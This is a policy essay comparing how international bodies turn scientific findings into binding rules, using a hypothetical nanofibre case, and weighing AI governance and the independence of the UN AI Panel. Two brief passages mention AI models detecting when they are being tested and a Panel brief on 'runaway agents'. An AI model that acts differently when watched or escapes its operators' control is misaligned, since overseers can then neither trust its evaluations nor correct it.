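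Voluntary funding is unreliable because donors can withdraw. A scanning office funded by two or three foundations would also have trouble convincing a suspicious government that its ranking was neutral. The regular budget would be safer, because the sum is small enough to keep when money is short and any cut would need the Assembly's approval. Before the office is funded, the next Secretary-General could publish the Board's yearly scan and send it to the Assembly, which would cost almost nothing and need no vote.

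## How scientific advice can become international law

A scanning office could tell governments which dangers most need a law, but someone else would have to make the law. Lopez-Claros and colleagues want their science offices to recommend legislation. In practice that phrase could describe a report that governments are free to ignore, or an expert finding that binds almost every country within months. From weakest to strongest, the main procedures are:

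| Procedure | Legal basis | Vote needed | How a state can avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate assessment (IPCC) | The panel's own procedures | Consensus | There is no rule to avoid |
| Labour convention | Constitution of the International Labour Organization, Article 19 | Two-thirds of delegates' votes | Decline to ratify |
| Chemical listing, Rotterdam Convention | Articles 5 to 7 and 22 | Consensus | Block the listing |
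| Chemical listing, Stockholm Convention | Articles 8 and 22 | Three-quarters, if consensus fails | Object within a year, or never opt in |
| Drug control | Drug conventions of 1961 (Article 3) and 1971 (Articles 2 and 17) | In the UN drugs commission, a simple majority (1961) or two-thirds of all members (1971) | Partial exemption, under the 1971 treaty only |
| Ozone adjustment | Montreal Protocol, Article 2(9) | Two-thirds, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, if consensus fails | Leave the treaty |
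| Security Council resolution | UN Charter, Articles 25 and 27 | Nine of 15 members and no veto | None |
| World legislation | Draft Article 10 of the 2020 proposal | Weighted majority | Win an appeal in court |

To see how they differ, suppose a company sells a nanomaterial, a fluorinated carbon fibre 50 nanometres thick, that makes clothing waterproof. By January 2027 doctors have found scarred lungs in the workers who spin it. The fibre does not break down, and every wash releases some of it into rivers. Biologists have found it in Arctic seals, whose pups are dying. One country makes most of the world's supply and opposes any control.

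### Assessment without a recommendation

The IPCC is not allowed to recommend policies. Governments approve its summaries line by line, but the summaries have no legal force, and governments do not have to welcome them. In 2015, governments asked the IPCC what 1.5°C of warming would mean, and it reported back in October 2018. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report, and the final text welcomed only its timely completion.

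This kind of work is also slow. The new chemicals panel might not report on the waterproof fibre until the early 2030s, and the producing country could then ignore the report.

An assessment matters much more if governments already have a procedure for acting on it. The UN Environment Programme's *Assessment of options for strengthening the science-policy interface at the international level* (2020) says that the scientific assessments under the Montreal Protocol significantly influenced later changes to the treaty.

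### A text that parliaments have to consider

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, has had a stronger kind of recommendation since 1919. Its annual conference adopts conventions, and each member government must submit each one to its legislature, or whichever body has the power to act on it, even if the government voted against the text. It has 12 months to do so, or 18 in exceptional circumstances. The legislature can still reject the convention, and the government then only has to report periodically on its law and on what prevents ratification.

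In June 2025 the conference adopted a convention on biological hazards at work, which covers infections that people catch on the job. Governments had until June 2026 to submit it, or December 2026 at the latest. Many will probably be late, because the ILO's committee of legal experts regularly names dozens of countries that have not submitted conventions adopted years earlier.

Ratification is uneven too. All 187 members have ratified the 1999 convention on the worst forms of child labour, but only about 35 have ratified the 1986 convention on asbestos. Russia and Kazakhstan, two of the largest asbestos producers, are among those 35. They could accept the convention because it allows the use of chrysotile, or white asbestos, if employers take precautions.

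The ILO could address the waterproof fibre's effects on workers' lungs but not its effects on seals. Its governing body would first have to put the subject on the conference's agenda, and the conference normally discusses a new convention in two successive years. The convention on biological hazards took a little over four years from the governing body's decision to adoption. At that pace, delegates would adopt a convention on the fibre in June 2031, and the last parliaments would receive it by the end of 2032.

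Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who vote separately. Employers therefore have a quarter of the votes, and if they all opposed the convention, they could block it with the support of about one in six government delegates. The producing country could not block it alone, but its parliament could refuse to ratify it. The parliament would first have to consider the convention, which would give the workers' union there a date on which to make its case.

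### Two treaties that list chemicals

Listing a chemical means adding it to a treaty's list of controlled substances, so that the treaty's duties apply to it. Governments then don't have to negotiate a new treaty for each chemical. Two conventions use expert committees to recommend listings, with very different results.

The Rotterdam Convention is the milder of the two because it bans no chemicals. Exporters may send a listed chemical only to countries that have agreed to receive it, and the treaty gives those countries information about the dangers. But a listing needs the consent of every party present, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) shows how often a party refuses. At the Rotterdam conference that spring, the parties considered ten substances and listed two, the pesticides carbosulfan and fenthion.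 They had agreed ten years earlier that fenthion met the criteria for listing.

Chrysotile asbestos has been blocked for longer. The parties agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria, but six still opposed listing it in 2025. In 2023 some governments tried to get around such vetoes by proposing a new annex for blocked chemicals, which would have applied only to countries that ratified it. The proposal narrowly missed the required three-quarters majority.

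The Stockholm Convention is much stricter. It aims to eliminate or restrict persistent organic pollutants, carbon-based chemicals that last for years, travel long distances, build up in living things and cause harm. A government nominates a chemical, and a review committee of 31 government-nominated experts checks it for those four properties. If the chemical has all four, the committee writes a risk profile to decide whether global action is needed. If so, it studies alternatives and costs, then recommends a listing to the conference of the parties. Both bodies try for consensus, but the committee can decide by a two-thirds majority and the conference by three-quarters.

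The conference has listed every substance that the committee has recommended. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025) puts the number at 22, which seems to leave out the three added in May 2025, so the total is 25. Sixteen of the 25 took four years from nomination to listing. Five took three years, including UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, took 11 years.

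So governments adopt the stricter rules more readily than the milder ones. On 4 May 2025, for example, the Stockholm conference agreed to eliminate the insecticide chlorpyrifos. Four days later, the Rotterdam conference could not agree that exporters should warn importers about it, because Russia objected.

The voting rule explains much of this difference. A country that refuses to compromise under Stockholm risks losing a vote, so it has a reason to bargain, whereas under Rotterdam it can refuse again at the next conference. But Stockholm also helps poorer countries pay for alternatives, and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, set aside $413 million for this in its latest funding period. Rotterdam has no such fund. Some of Rotterdam's opponents also fear that private certification bodies treat a listing as a ban, although observers dispute this.

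The waterproof fibre would be hard to list under the Rotterdam Convention. Governments in two regions would have to restrict it at home and notify the convention before its committee could consider it. The producing country could then block the listing at every conference, normally held every two years. Picecchi (2018), in *Tiny Things with a Huge Impact*, an analysis of how existing treaties might cover nanomaterials, expects gaps in the evidence to give such a country an excuse. He adds that the parties would have to list nanomaterials one by one, because size is the only thing they have in common.

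### Endosulfan and voting on science

The Stockholm committee first had to use its voting rule when it considered endosulfan, an insecticide that farmers sprayed on crops such as cotton and cashews. The European Union nominated it in 2007. India, the largest producer, opposed the listing throughout. The committee voted in 2008 that endosulfan met the screening criteria, in 2009 that it needed global action, and in 2010 that the conference should list it. Tupper's *Dispatch from Geneva 4*, a campaigner's account of the 2010 meeting, gives the final count as 24 in favour, none against and five abstentions.

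At the 2011 conference, India objected to the procedure as well as the result. It argued that the committee should decide such questions by consensus, not by vote, according to Down To Earth's *India softens its stand on endosulfan*. This argument is serious because a vote adds nothing to the evidence, and a government that loses one can more easily claim that politics decided the matter.

The committee was voting on whether the evidence justified action against endosulfan, not on a factual question such as how long it lasts in soil. Whether to act is partly a judgement, and competent experts can disagree about it indefinitely. Under a consensus rule, an expert from a producing country could keep a pesticide on the market by remaining unconvinced. Kohler (2019), in *Institutionalizing Norms of Global Science Advice*, says the committee overcame a "fixation on consensus" and wonders how much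 longer farmers would have used endosulfan if it had not.

The 2011 conference listed endosulfan without a vote. India agreed after developed countries made a pledge and after it won temporary exemptions for some crops, the last of which expired in 2017. PAN, a network that campaigns against pesticides, was sure that India would have lost a vote but less sure that the other countries would have dared to hold one.

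Four years later, India blocked the listing of pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, and Switzerland called the first vote in the convention's history. Parties backed the listing by 94 votes to two, with eight abstentions, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Toxic pesticide globally banned after UN negotiations*. Even the EU, which had nominated the chemical, expressed "deep regret" that a vote had been necessary, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–15 May 2015* (2015).

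This reluctance continued in October 2025, when the committee considered brominated dioxins and furans, toxic by-products of burning waste and of making some flame retardants. Members from India, China and the Maldives thought the evidence too weak for the next stage. The committee postponed the decision for a year, although its rules allowed a vote. According to BRS Conventions (2025), the joint secretariat's account, the experts did agree that the chemicals had the properties of persistent organic pollutants. IISD reports that the next Stockholm conference will have no new chemicals to consider, for the first time since 2009.

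### Exemptions and opt-outs

The Stockholm committee is less powerful than its record of 25 out of 25 suggests, because the conference decides which uses a listing will allow. In 2025 governments arrived with long lists of uses they wanted to continue. They listed chlorpyrifos but still allow it against locusts, cattle ticks and termites, among other pests. AgriBusiness Global's *India* reports that the Indian pesticide industry had led strong opposition to the listing with its government's support, and that the exemptions last five years. For medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, used to soften plastics, some exemptions run until 2041. The committee had not considered many of these uses necessary, and it had never heard of others because the companies or defence ministries concerned had sent it no information.

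UV-328 shows what can go wrong when a committee depends on industry for its facts. Airlines' representatives told the experts that manufacturers were already replacing it in sealing tape and adhesives. Governments listed it in 2023 without an exemption for aircraft, and it then turned up in nearly 4,000 new planes due for delivery to more than 60 countries. Ethiopia asked for an exemption, and in 2025 the conference reopened a listing for the first time to grant one until the end of 2030. The exemption was sensible because each plane contained only 8 or 9 grams, but it also taught other industries that they can ignore the committee and ask for an exemption later.

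A country can also avoid a listing altogether by opting out, which means objecting to the new rule within a set time. The Stockholm Convention allows one year from the UN's official notice. The rule binds a country that does nothing, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only governments that actively accept it. Several countries that were waiting for aircraft opted out of the UV-328 listing.

The notice and the waiting period add to the delay. According to the Stockholm Convention secretariat, the listings made in May 2023 took effect 21 months later, on 26 February 2025. The United Nations treaty record lists notices dated 9 October and 16 December 2025 for the 2025 conference, so the new rules should take effect for most parties in the last three months of 2026.

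Some countries, including China, India and Russia, declared when they joined that no new listing would bind them until they ratified it, so they opt in to new listings instead of opting out. In October 2020 the Indian cabinet agreed to ratify the listings of seven chemicals, five of which had been on the treaty's list since 2009.

Opt-outs are common outside this treaty. The amended text of a regional agreement on the same pollutants, published by the UK government (2024), lets new controls agreed by consensus take effect after a year unless a party objects. WHO's member states amended its health regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them in July 2025.

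The Stockholm Convention is the best existing route for the waterproof fibre, which can be considered only because it is organic. Picecchi notes that many nanomaterials, such as metals and carbon nanotubes, fall outside the treaty. The screening test would be harder to pass. One sign that a chemical builds up in living things is a concentration in fish more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. This test works well for dissolved chemicals, but *The Minderoo-Monaco Commission on Plastics and Human Health* reports that scientists cannot yet reliably measure the build-up of plastic particles smaller than 10 micrometres. The fibre is much thinner than that. The committee can also accept evidence from wildlife, so findings from the seals might determine whether the fibre passes.

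If a government nominated the fibre in spring 2027, the committee could screen it that autumn, write the risk profile in 2028 and recommend a listing in 2029. The next conference would be in 2031, and the rule would take effect around the start of 2033. Eleven of the committee's 31 members could vote the proposal down, and three or four determined members might get it postponed. At the conference, opponents would need more than a quarter of the votes to block the listing. The producing country would probably opt out after failing to stop the listing. It would still lose most of its export market, because countries bound by the listing could no longer import the fibre for ordinary use.

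### New drugs

Under the UN's drug treaties, expert findings can become law faster. A WHO committee examines a drug's effects and its potential for abuse, and WHO sends a recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose 53 member governments are elected. Under the 1971 treaty, WHO's assessment is "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission may also weigh social, economic and legal factors. Its decision binds all parties to the treaty, including those not on the Commission.

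In October 2024 the WHO committee reviewed four nitazenes, synthetic opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl. The Commission voted to control them in March 2025. Under the 1961 treaty, a decision takes effect for each country when it receives the UN's notice. Under the 1971 treaty, a decision takes effect after 180 days. A country in exceptional circumstances may decline some of the 1971 treaty's controls but must apply a minimum. Any party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to overturn a decision.

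The speed of the process depends on how much governments agree about the drug. Hardly any government defends nitazenes, and their makers do not send lobbyists. Governments were much more divided over cannabis. In January 2019 WHO made six recommendations, including that cannabis should leave the treaty's strictest category. The Commission did not vote until December 2020, when it accepted that recommendation by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention, and rejected the other five. Governments in the Commission seem much more willing to follow expert advice to tighten controls than advice to relax them.

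The treaties also lag behind the development of new drugs. The UN's drugs office has recorded more than 1,200 new psychoactive substances, and the Commission has listed only a small fraction of them. A manufacturer can slightly change a listed molecule to make a new drug that is not on the list.

### Adjustments to the ozone treaty

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already controls, and the new limits bind every party six months after the UN notifies them. A country can avoid the new limits only by leaving the treaty. It must give a year's notice, and it can't do so until four years after taking on the treaty's obligations. So that poorer countries aren't outvoted, new limits need a two-thirds majority overall and separate majorities among developed and developing countries.

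The parties have made adjustments several times since 1990, always by consensus. The original 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996, without any parliament having to ratify either change.

This power covers only chemicals already on the treaty's list. To control a new group of chemicals, the parties have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2009, governments first proposed adding hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. They agreed in 2016, and the amendment took effect in 2019. The power to act without an amendment therefore suits a known danger that scientists now consider worse than they first thought. It could not be used to control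 the waterproof fibre, which does not harm ozone.

### Laws from the Security Council

The Security Council has used its binding powers to make states pass laws. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required every state to make financing terrorism a crime. The Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush asked for it. It obliges states to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of terrorists' hands, and to control the materials and technology for making them.

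Nearly every state has since sent the Council at least one report on what it has done, but many still lack some of the laws. The Council has never punished a state solely for lacking them. In 2022 it renewed its monitoring committee for ten years, which suggests that the Council doesn't expect the work to be finished soon.

Resolution 1540 is an uncertain model for a science body, because no scientific assessment came before it. Diplomats were reacting to terrorism and to the discovery that the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology. The Security Council would be unlikely to treat the waterproof fibre as a threat to international peace because it killed seals and scarred people's lungs. If a terrorist group planned to release the fibre into a city's ventilation systems, the Council might require all states to outlaw such attacks within months. The Council would still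 not restrict the clothing trade, and a permanent member that produced the fibre could veto even the narrow measure.

### The legislature of the 2020 proposal

The 2020 proposal would give science the most direct route to binding rules. As with the plastic-eating microbe, the technology office would draft a law on the waterproof fibre and the reformed Assembly would vote on it. The producing country could escape the law only by winning an appeal. The Assembly's initial powers over the global environment would cover pollution in the Arctic but probably not harm to factory workers.

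No global legislature exists, so any estimate of its speed is a guess. The European Union is the nearest working example, because its laws bind 27 countries and it usually passes them by majority. It has also regulated titanium dioxide, a white colouring used in sweets and sauces, which consists partly of nanoparticles. In May 2021 the EU's food safety agency concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. National representatives backed a ban that October, the European Commission adopted it in January 2022, and sales of newly made food containing the additive had to stop that August, 15 months after the agency's conclusion. If the Assembly worked as quickly, a law on the fibre could take effect in spring 2028, nearly five years before a Stockholm listing.

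The EU also shows how courts can end up judging the science. In 2020 the Commission classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled, on the advice of a different expert committee. Manufacturers sued. In 2022 EU judges annulled the classification because the committee had used the wrong particle density to estimate how badly the powder had clogged the lungs of rats in a key study. The EU's highest court upheld the judgment in August 2025. A similar detail could easily decide an appeal over a world law, and the International Court of Justice has much less experience with such questions than EU courts.

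EU governments had accepted majority voting and a common court by treaty before any of this happened. The Assembly would need the same consent from countries with far less in common. If the producing country persuaded enough others to vote against the draft or leave it off the agenda, the fibre would stay on sale.

### Rules for AI and digital misuse

Most of these procedures add to an existing treaty, and there is no worldwide treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Other countries may join, but the convention has no list of forbidden systems and lets governments exempt national security. The UN General Assembly adopted a treaty on digital crime in December 2024, which takes effect once 40 states ratify it. That treaty covers offences such as breaking into computers but does not limit what governments may do to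 each other's networks.

Governments have already applied a procedure like the ILO's to AI. UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit every UNESCO recommendation to their competent authorities within a year. In November 2021 all 193 members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, under which AI should not be used for mass surveillance or social scoring. The duty to submit is weak, but it applies to any subject within UNESCO's field and requires neither a list nor a precise definition of AI. Governments could agree to treat proposals based on the UN AI Panel's findings in the same way. The Panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so someone else would have to write the proposals.

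Software is more difficult to list than chemicals. A chemist can say exactly which molecules a listing covers, but the same code may be used as a weapon or as a safety test. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to their common list to stop companies from selling hacking tools to repressive governments. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered ordinary tools for finding and reporting flaws, and in 2017 the members added exceptions for that work.

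A treaty on AI could list a measurable threshold instead. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission may change that number unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. This procedure closely resembles an ozone adjustment. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so the threshold can become outdated without anybody breaking the rule. Dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice reliable help with a biological weapon, would be better to list if experts could test for them properly, but some models can currently detect when they are being tested.

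The Stockholm Convention's process would be far too slow for AI. A rule takes about six years from nomination, and in that time the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete would grow more than a thousandfold, even at the slower growth rate cited by the AI Panel. The drug treaties are a better model, because five months from expert review to a binding vote would be fast enough to be useful. The 1961 convention also allows the Commission to ask for temporary controls before WHO has finished its review. An AI treaty could create a similar small commission with fixed criteria and a yearly meeting. Its votes would probably be closer than those on nitazenes, because AI companies have government support that nitazene dealers lack.

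The Security Council is the only body that could now bind every country on AI. Its Resolution 1540 already applies to terrorists who make biological weapons, whether they use an AI model or a textbook, but it does not require states to make developers test their models for this risk. The Council could add that requirement quickly if its permanent members wanted it. Two of those members, the United States and China, together host most of the world's computing power for AI, and either could veto it.

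Existing agencies could also make rules for AI within their own industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization's council adopts safety and security standards by a two-thirds vote. They take effect unless a majority of member states disapprove, but a country that cannot comply may notify the organization of how its own rules differ. Since 2018 one standard has required states to ensure that airlines, airports and others identify their critical computer systems and protect them against attack. The council could adopt a standard for AI in cockpits or control towers in the same way, without a new treaty. This would help protect the services that a large cyberattack might bring down, but it would not apply to a laboratory training a new model.

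An expert commission on AI would need a new treaty. Governments decided to write the UN cybercrime convention in December 2019 and finished it five years later. If they began an AI treaty in 2027 and worked at the same speed, the commission could not hold its first vote before 2032.

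## Independence from governments, companies and the UN itself

The closer experts come to making law, the more governments and companies gain by influencing them. If a committee's finding can close an export market, the producer has a strong incentive to get a friendly expert onto the committee. Most science bodies call themselves independent, but this means little unless they specify from whom and in what respects.

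*Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees* (Hoffman, Ottersen and colleagues, 2018) describes interviews that another team held with 35 senior WHO staff. The interviews suggested that a committee needs autonomy from the institution that convenes it, the institutions its members come from, and whoever receives its advice. For a UN body, that means autonomy from the UN's own offices, the members' universities and companies, and governments.

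Outsiders can influence a science body by controlling its members, the questions it studies, its money, staff, data or final wording. A government that cannot edit a report may still be able to prevent it from being written. The table compares the IPCC, the UN AI Panel and the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995.

| | IPCC | UN AI Panel | US Office of Technology Assessment |
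|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments nominate most authors, and a bureau elected by governments selects them | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | A board of legislators appointed the director, who hired staff |
| Questions | Governments approve each report's outline | The Panel chooses, within its mandate | Mostly requests from committees of Congress |
| Money | Voluntary, mainly from governments | Voluntary, from governments and a foundation | Congress's yearly budget |
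| Staff | A secretariat at the World Meteorological Organization, and units that governments help to fund | UN offices and agencies | Its own |
| Data | Mostly published research | Published research and whatever companies disclose | Published research and information from federal agencies |
| Final wording | Governments, for the summary | The Panel | The office, though the board controlled release |

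### Credible, relevant and legitimate

The standard account of what makes scientific advice effective comes from research on environmental policy that David Cash and colleagues published in 2003. They argued that advice influences decisions when its users find it credible, relevant and legitimate. Hoffman and colleagues use almost the same terms, but say "quality" instead of "credibility". Advice has quality if the science is adequate and accurate, relevance if it bears on a decision somebody has to make, and legitimacy if the process was unbiased and dealt fairly with people whose values and interests conflict.

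Independence, expertise, usefulness to governments and broad representation can conflict. If a panel on AI excluded everyone who works for an AI company, the public would have more reason to think it fair, but the panel would lose people with inside knowledge of the newest models. Governments that choose a panel's questions will probably get answers they can use, but they may avoid asking about their own industries. Seats for every region make a committee more legitimate but also larger, and discussion is difficult in a committee of a hundred people.

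Some improvements involve little sacrifice, such as publishing the evidence behind each finding. Other scientists can then check the evidence, and governments can see that nobody hid anything. It makes sense to adopt such measures before arguing about the hard choices.

### How governments approve the IPCC's summary

Governments take part in an IPCC report from the beginning. They agree on its outline and nominate authors. Outside experts review the authors' first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. The authors also write a summary for policymakers, a few dozen pages long, and governments send written comments on it before the final meeting.

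That meeting usually lasts about a week. The chair shows the summary on a screen one sentence at a time, and any delegation may propose a change. The authors say whether the full report supports the new wording. If nobody objects, the chair declares the sentence approved and moves on to the next. Small groups meet separately to seek wording for disputed passages that everyone can accept. If they fail, the passage usually comes out, although a government may ask for its differing view to go on record. Governments then accept the full chapters without debating each line, and the authors correct any inconsistencies with the summary.

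The authors can refuse a sentence that the chapters don't support, but they cannot stop governments from removing a supported one. The procedure therefore protects readers well against false statements but poorly against omissions.

The omissions can be large. In Berlin in April 2014, governments approved the summary on ways to reduce emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international agreements, complained that delegates had removed almost 75 per cent of the summary's section on international cooperation. Any text that made even one government uncomfortable had to be removed. Delegates also took out charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have affected the climate negotiations then under way. In Brussels in 2007, China and Saudi Arabia objected to the claim of "very high confidence" that climate change was already affecting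 nature on every continent, and the final version stated the finding without a level of confidence.

A more systematic study found milder effects than these famous cases suggest. In 2016 Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of IPCC summaries with the approved versions. Government review and approval had generally made the summaries longer, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent reports, although politically sensitive passages on which governments could not agree became shorter. The team followed one summary through every stage and found that most of the changes came before the final meeting, as the authors responded to written comments. Those changes mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous.

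Mach and two of her co-authors had helped run the working group that wrote that summary, so they were partly judging their own work. Length is also a poor measure of strength, because added caveats can make a summary longer. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that governments routinely remove much of the substance from the reports. It also fits Stavins's complaint, since he lost the kind of text that Mach's team found shrinking.

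In return for these losses, governments are supposed to become committed to the findings. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) credit line-by-line approval with securing political support from all 195 participating governments, but warn that it slows the work and may soften it. In Madrid in November 1995, for example, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought a sentence about human influence on the climate. Delegates and scientists tried one adjective after another before settling on a "discernible" influence. The word was cautious, but governments could no longer easily claim in negotiations that the science had found no human influence. Two years later, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on rich countries' emissions.

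Approving a summary can also commit a government to very little. When governments approved the summary of the report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, the United States stated for the record that acceptance did not imply endorsement. Two months later, it was one of four governments that refused to welcome the report.

Line-by-line approval by governments suits a slow danger to which nearly every country contributes. It would work much less well for a new technology that two or three countries control, because the most useful sentence in the summary might identify whose laboratories are taking the risk, and governments would cut that sentence first.

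### The UN AI Panel as the opposite design

No government approves the UN AI Panel's text. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, UN officials do not review or approve it either. Governments agreed to this design only after arguing over how much influence they should have.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which to guide the Panel's administration and governance. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Their position sounds more principled, but it was also easier for them to hold, because their companies and universities do most of the world's AI research. A panel that only read published work would see much from their point of view. A poorer country might reasonably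 want another way to get its problems onto the agenda.

The first draft of the resolution offered a compromise, dividing the Panel into an Expert Committee, which would control the research and reports, and an Advisory Committee (quoted in International Chamber of Commerce, 2025). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, suggested another compromise, with a separate advisory council to review reports and a limit on experts with industry ties in each working group. The final resolution contains neither a second committee nor such a limit.

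It also contains almost nothing about procedure. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making. The AI Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both write and apply such rules, so the members in effect regulate their own conflicts. The EU's panel of AI experts has a firmer basis. Under the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), it must adopt rules of procedure, including on voting, by simple majority and in agreement with its secretariat, and review them at least every two years.

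Governments keep some influence over the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They appointed its members, and its co-chairs may have to listen to their views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel wrote in July that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Most importantly, the Assembly can end the Panel's mandate at the review that begins in September 2027, so members who want the Panel to continue have a reason not to displease too many governments before then.

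#### The UN's own offices

Governments also wanted to keep UN agencies at a distance. Oweke describes agencies that compete for a shrinking supply of donations, fight over mandates and lobby governments to protect those mandates. An agency with its own AI programme might well want the Panel to find that the programme should be expanded. Governments therefore meant the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, and the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to draw on capacities across the UN system.

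That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, and the secretariat also includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. According to the Inquirer, the same three bodies reviewed the candidates for the Panel. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the science. According to the July report, its three drafting and editing staff answered to the Panel on content and to United Nations University on administration. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments but does not say whom they answered to.

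The risk of officials steering the committee seems modest. Members have promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source, and forty prominent scientists are unlikely to let a junior official rewrite their conclusions. But most of them hold other jobs and meet online, so whoever prepares the first draft and chooses its evidence can influence them without giving any instructions.

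#### Members and donors from the technology industry

Nearly everyone in the negotiations agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows that four of its 40 members work for American ones: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. A fifth is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops AI. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine objected to a Russian expert because of a possible conflict of interest.

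The resolution bars UN employees from membership but not employees of companies or governments. It allows no more than two members from any one employer, but twenty companies in the same industry could supply all 40 members without breaking this limit. The disclosure rule is stronger. The first draft required candidates to disclose their interests, while a UN General Assembly draft of June 2025 only encouraged them to. The final text made disclosure compulsory again, both at nomination and afterwards, but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures.

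Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, think independence is the Panel's main weakness. The July report named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It did not give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or include declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that an outside interest controls the Panel, but they want enough detail for others to check.

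They also object that the Panel criticises developers for testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. This is a fair point, though the Panel has little other evidence to use. Their complaint that the report puts catastrophic risk ahead of everyday harms is weaker, because most of the report covers subjects other than catastrophic risk. But they are right that the Panel never explains how it chose its priorities.

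The dispute over donors sharpened in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. Such ties would not prove that any finding had changed, and the Panel's brief on OpenAI's runaway agents, published four days earlier, was unflattering to the company. Without published declarations of interest, neither side can settle the matter. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that such allegations can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

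Independent funding is also hard to find. Tech Policy Press, which published the critique by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed beneath the article that it had received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up its Office of Technology Assessment because it did not trust the advice available from the executive branch. In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in government agencies. The new office would answer only to Congress, and its governing board would have equal numbers of senators and representatives, and of Democrats and Republicans.

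The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* says the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in a little over two decades, and that many readers found them balanced and authoritative. To stay neutral, the office normally set out options and their likely effects in its reports and left the choice to Congress.

The office still got into disputes despite this care. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. The Defense Department wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office refused, which it could do because the department did not fund it.

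Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Republicans had won both houses in November 1994, for the first time in forty years, after promising smaller government, and they looked for cuts in Congress's own spending. The office cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of that spending. Critics said its reports were expensive, took too long for the pace of legislation and sometimes showed bias. The central argument against the office was that it duplicated work that other bodies could do.

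Budget cutting explains the timing of the office's closure better than punishment for unwelcome advice does. Some Republicans still resented Carter's missile paper, but it was eleven years old by then. The more useful lesson may be that trying to offend neither party protected the office's reputation but left neither party needing it enough to fight hard for its budget.

Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget included no money for it. The Government Accountability Office, another congressional agency, took over some of the work and produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. The duplication argument was partly right, since others could do the work, although hardly anyone did for many years.

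An advisory office can survive even when its client controls its budget, despite the American office's closure. Britain's parliament has had a similar office since 1989 and Germany's since 1990, and both have outlasted several changes of government. The UN's early-alert centre fared more like the American office, shrinking after 1993. A global body would be somewhat safer than the American office because no single election could change the majority among 193 governments. But it would be more exposed in another way, because a few rich countries pay most of the UN's bills.

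### What research says about committees

Research has not settled which features make a scientific committee work. Hoffman and colleagues found few rigorous studies, and most of the relevant literature consists of case studies and opinion pieces. A team writing in their collection searched seven databases for systematic reviews of committee design and found 1,895, of which six met its criteria.

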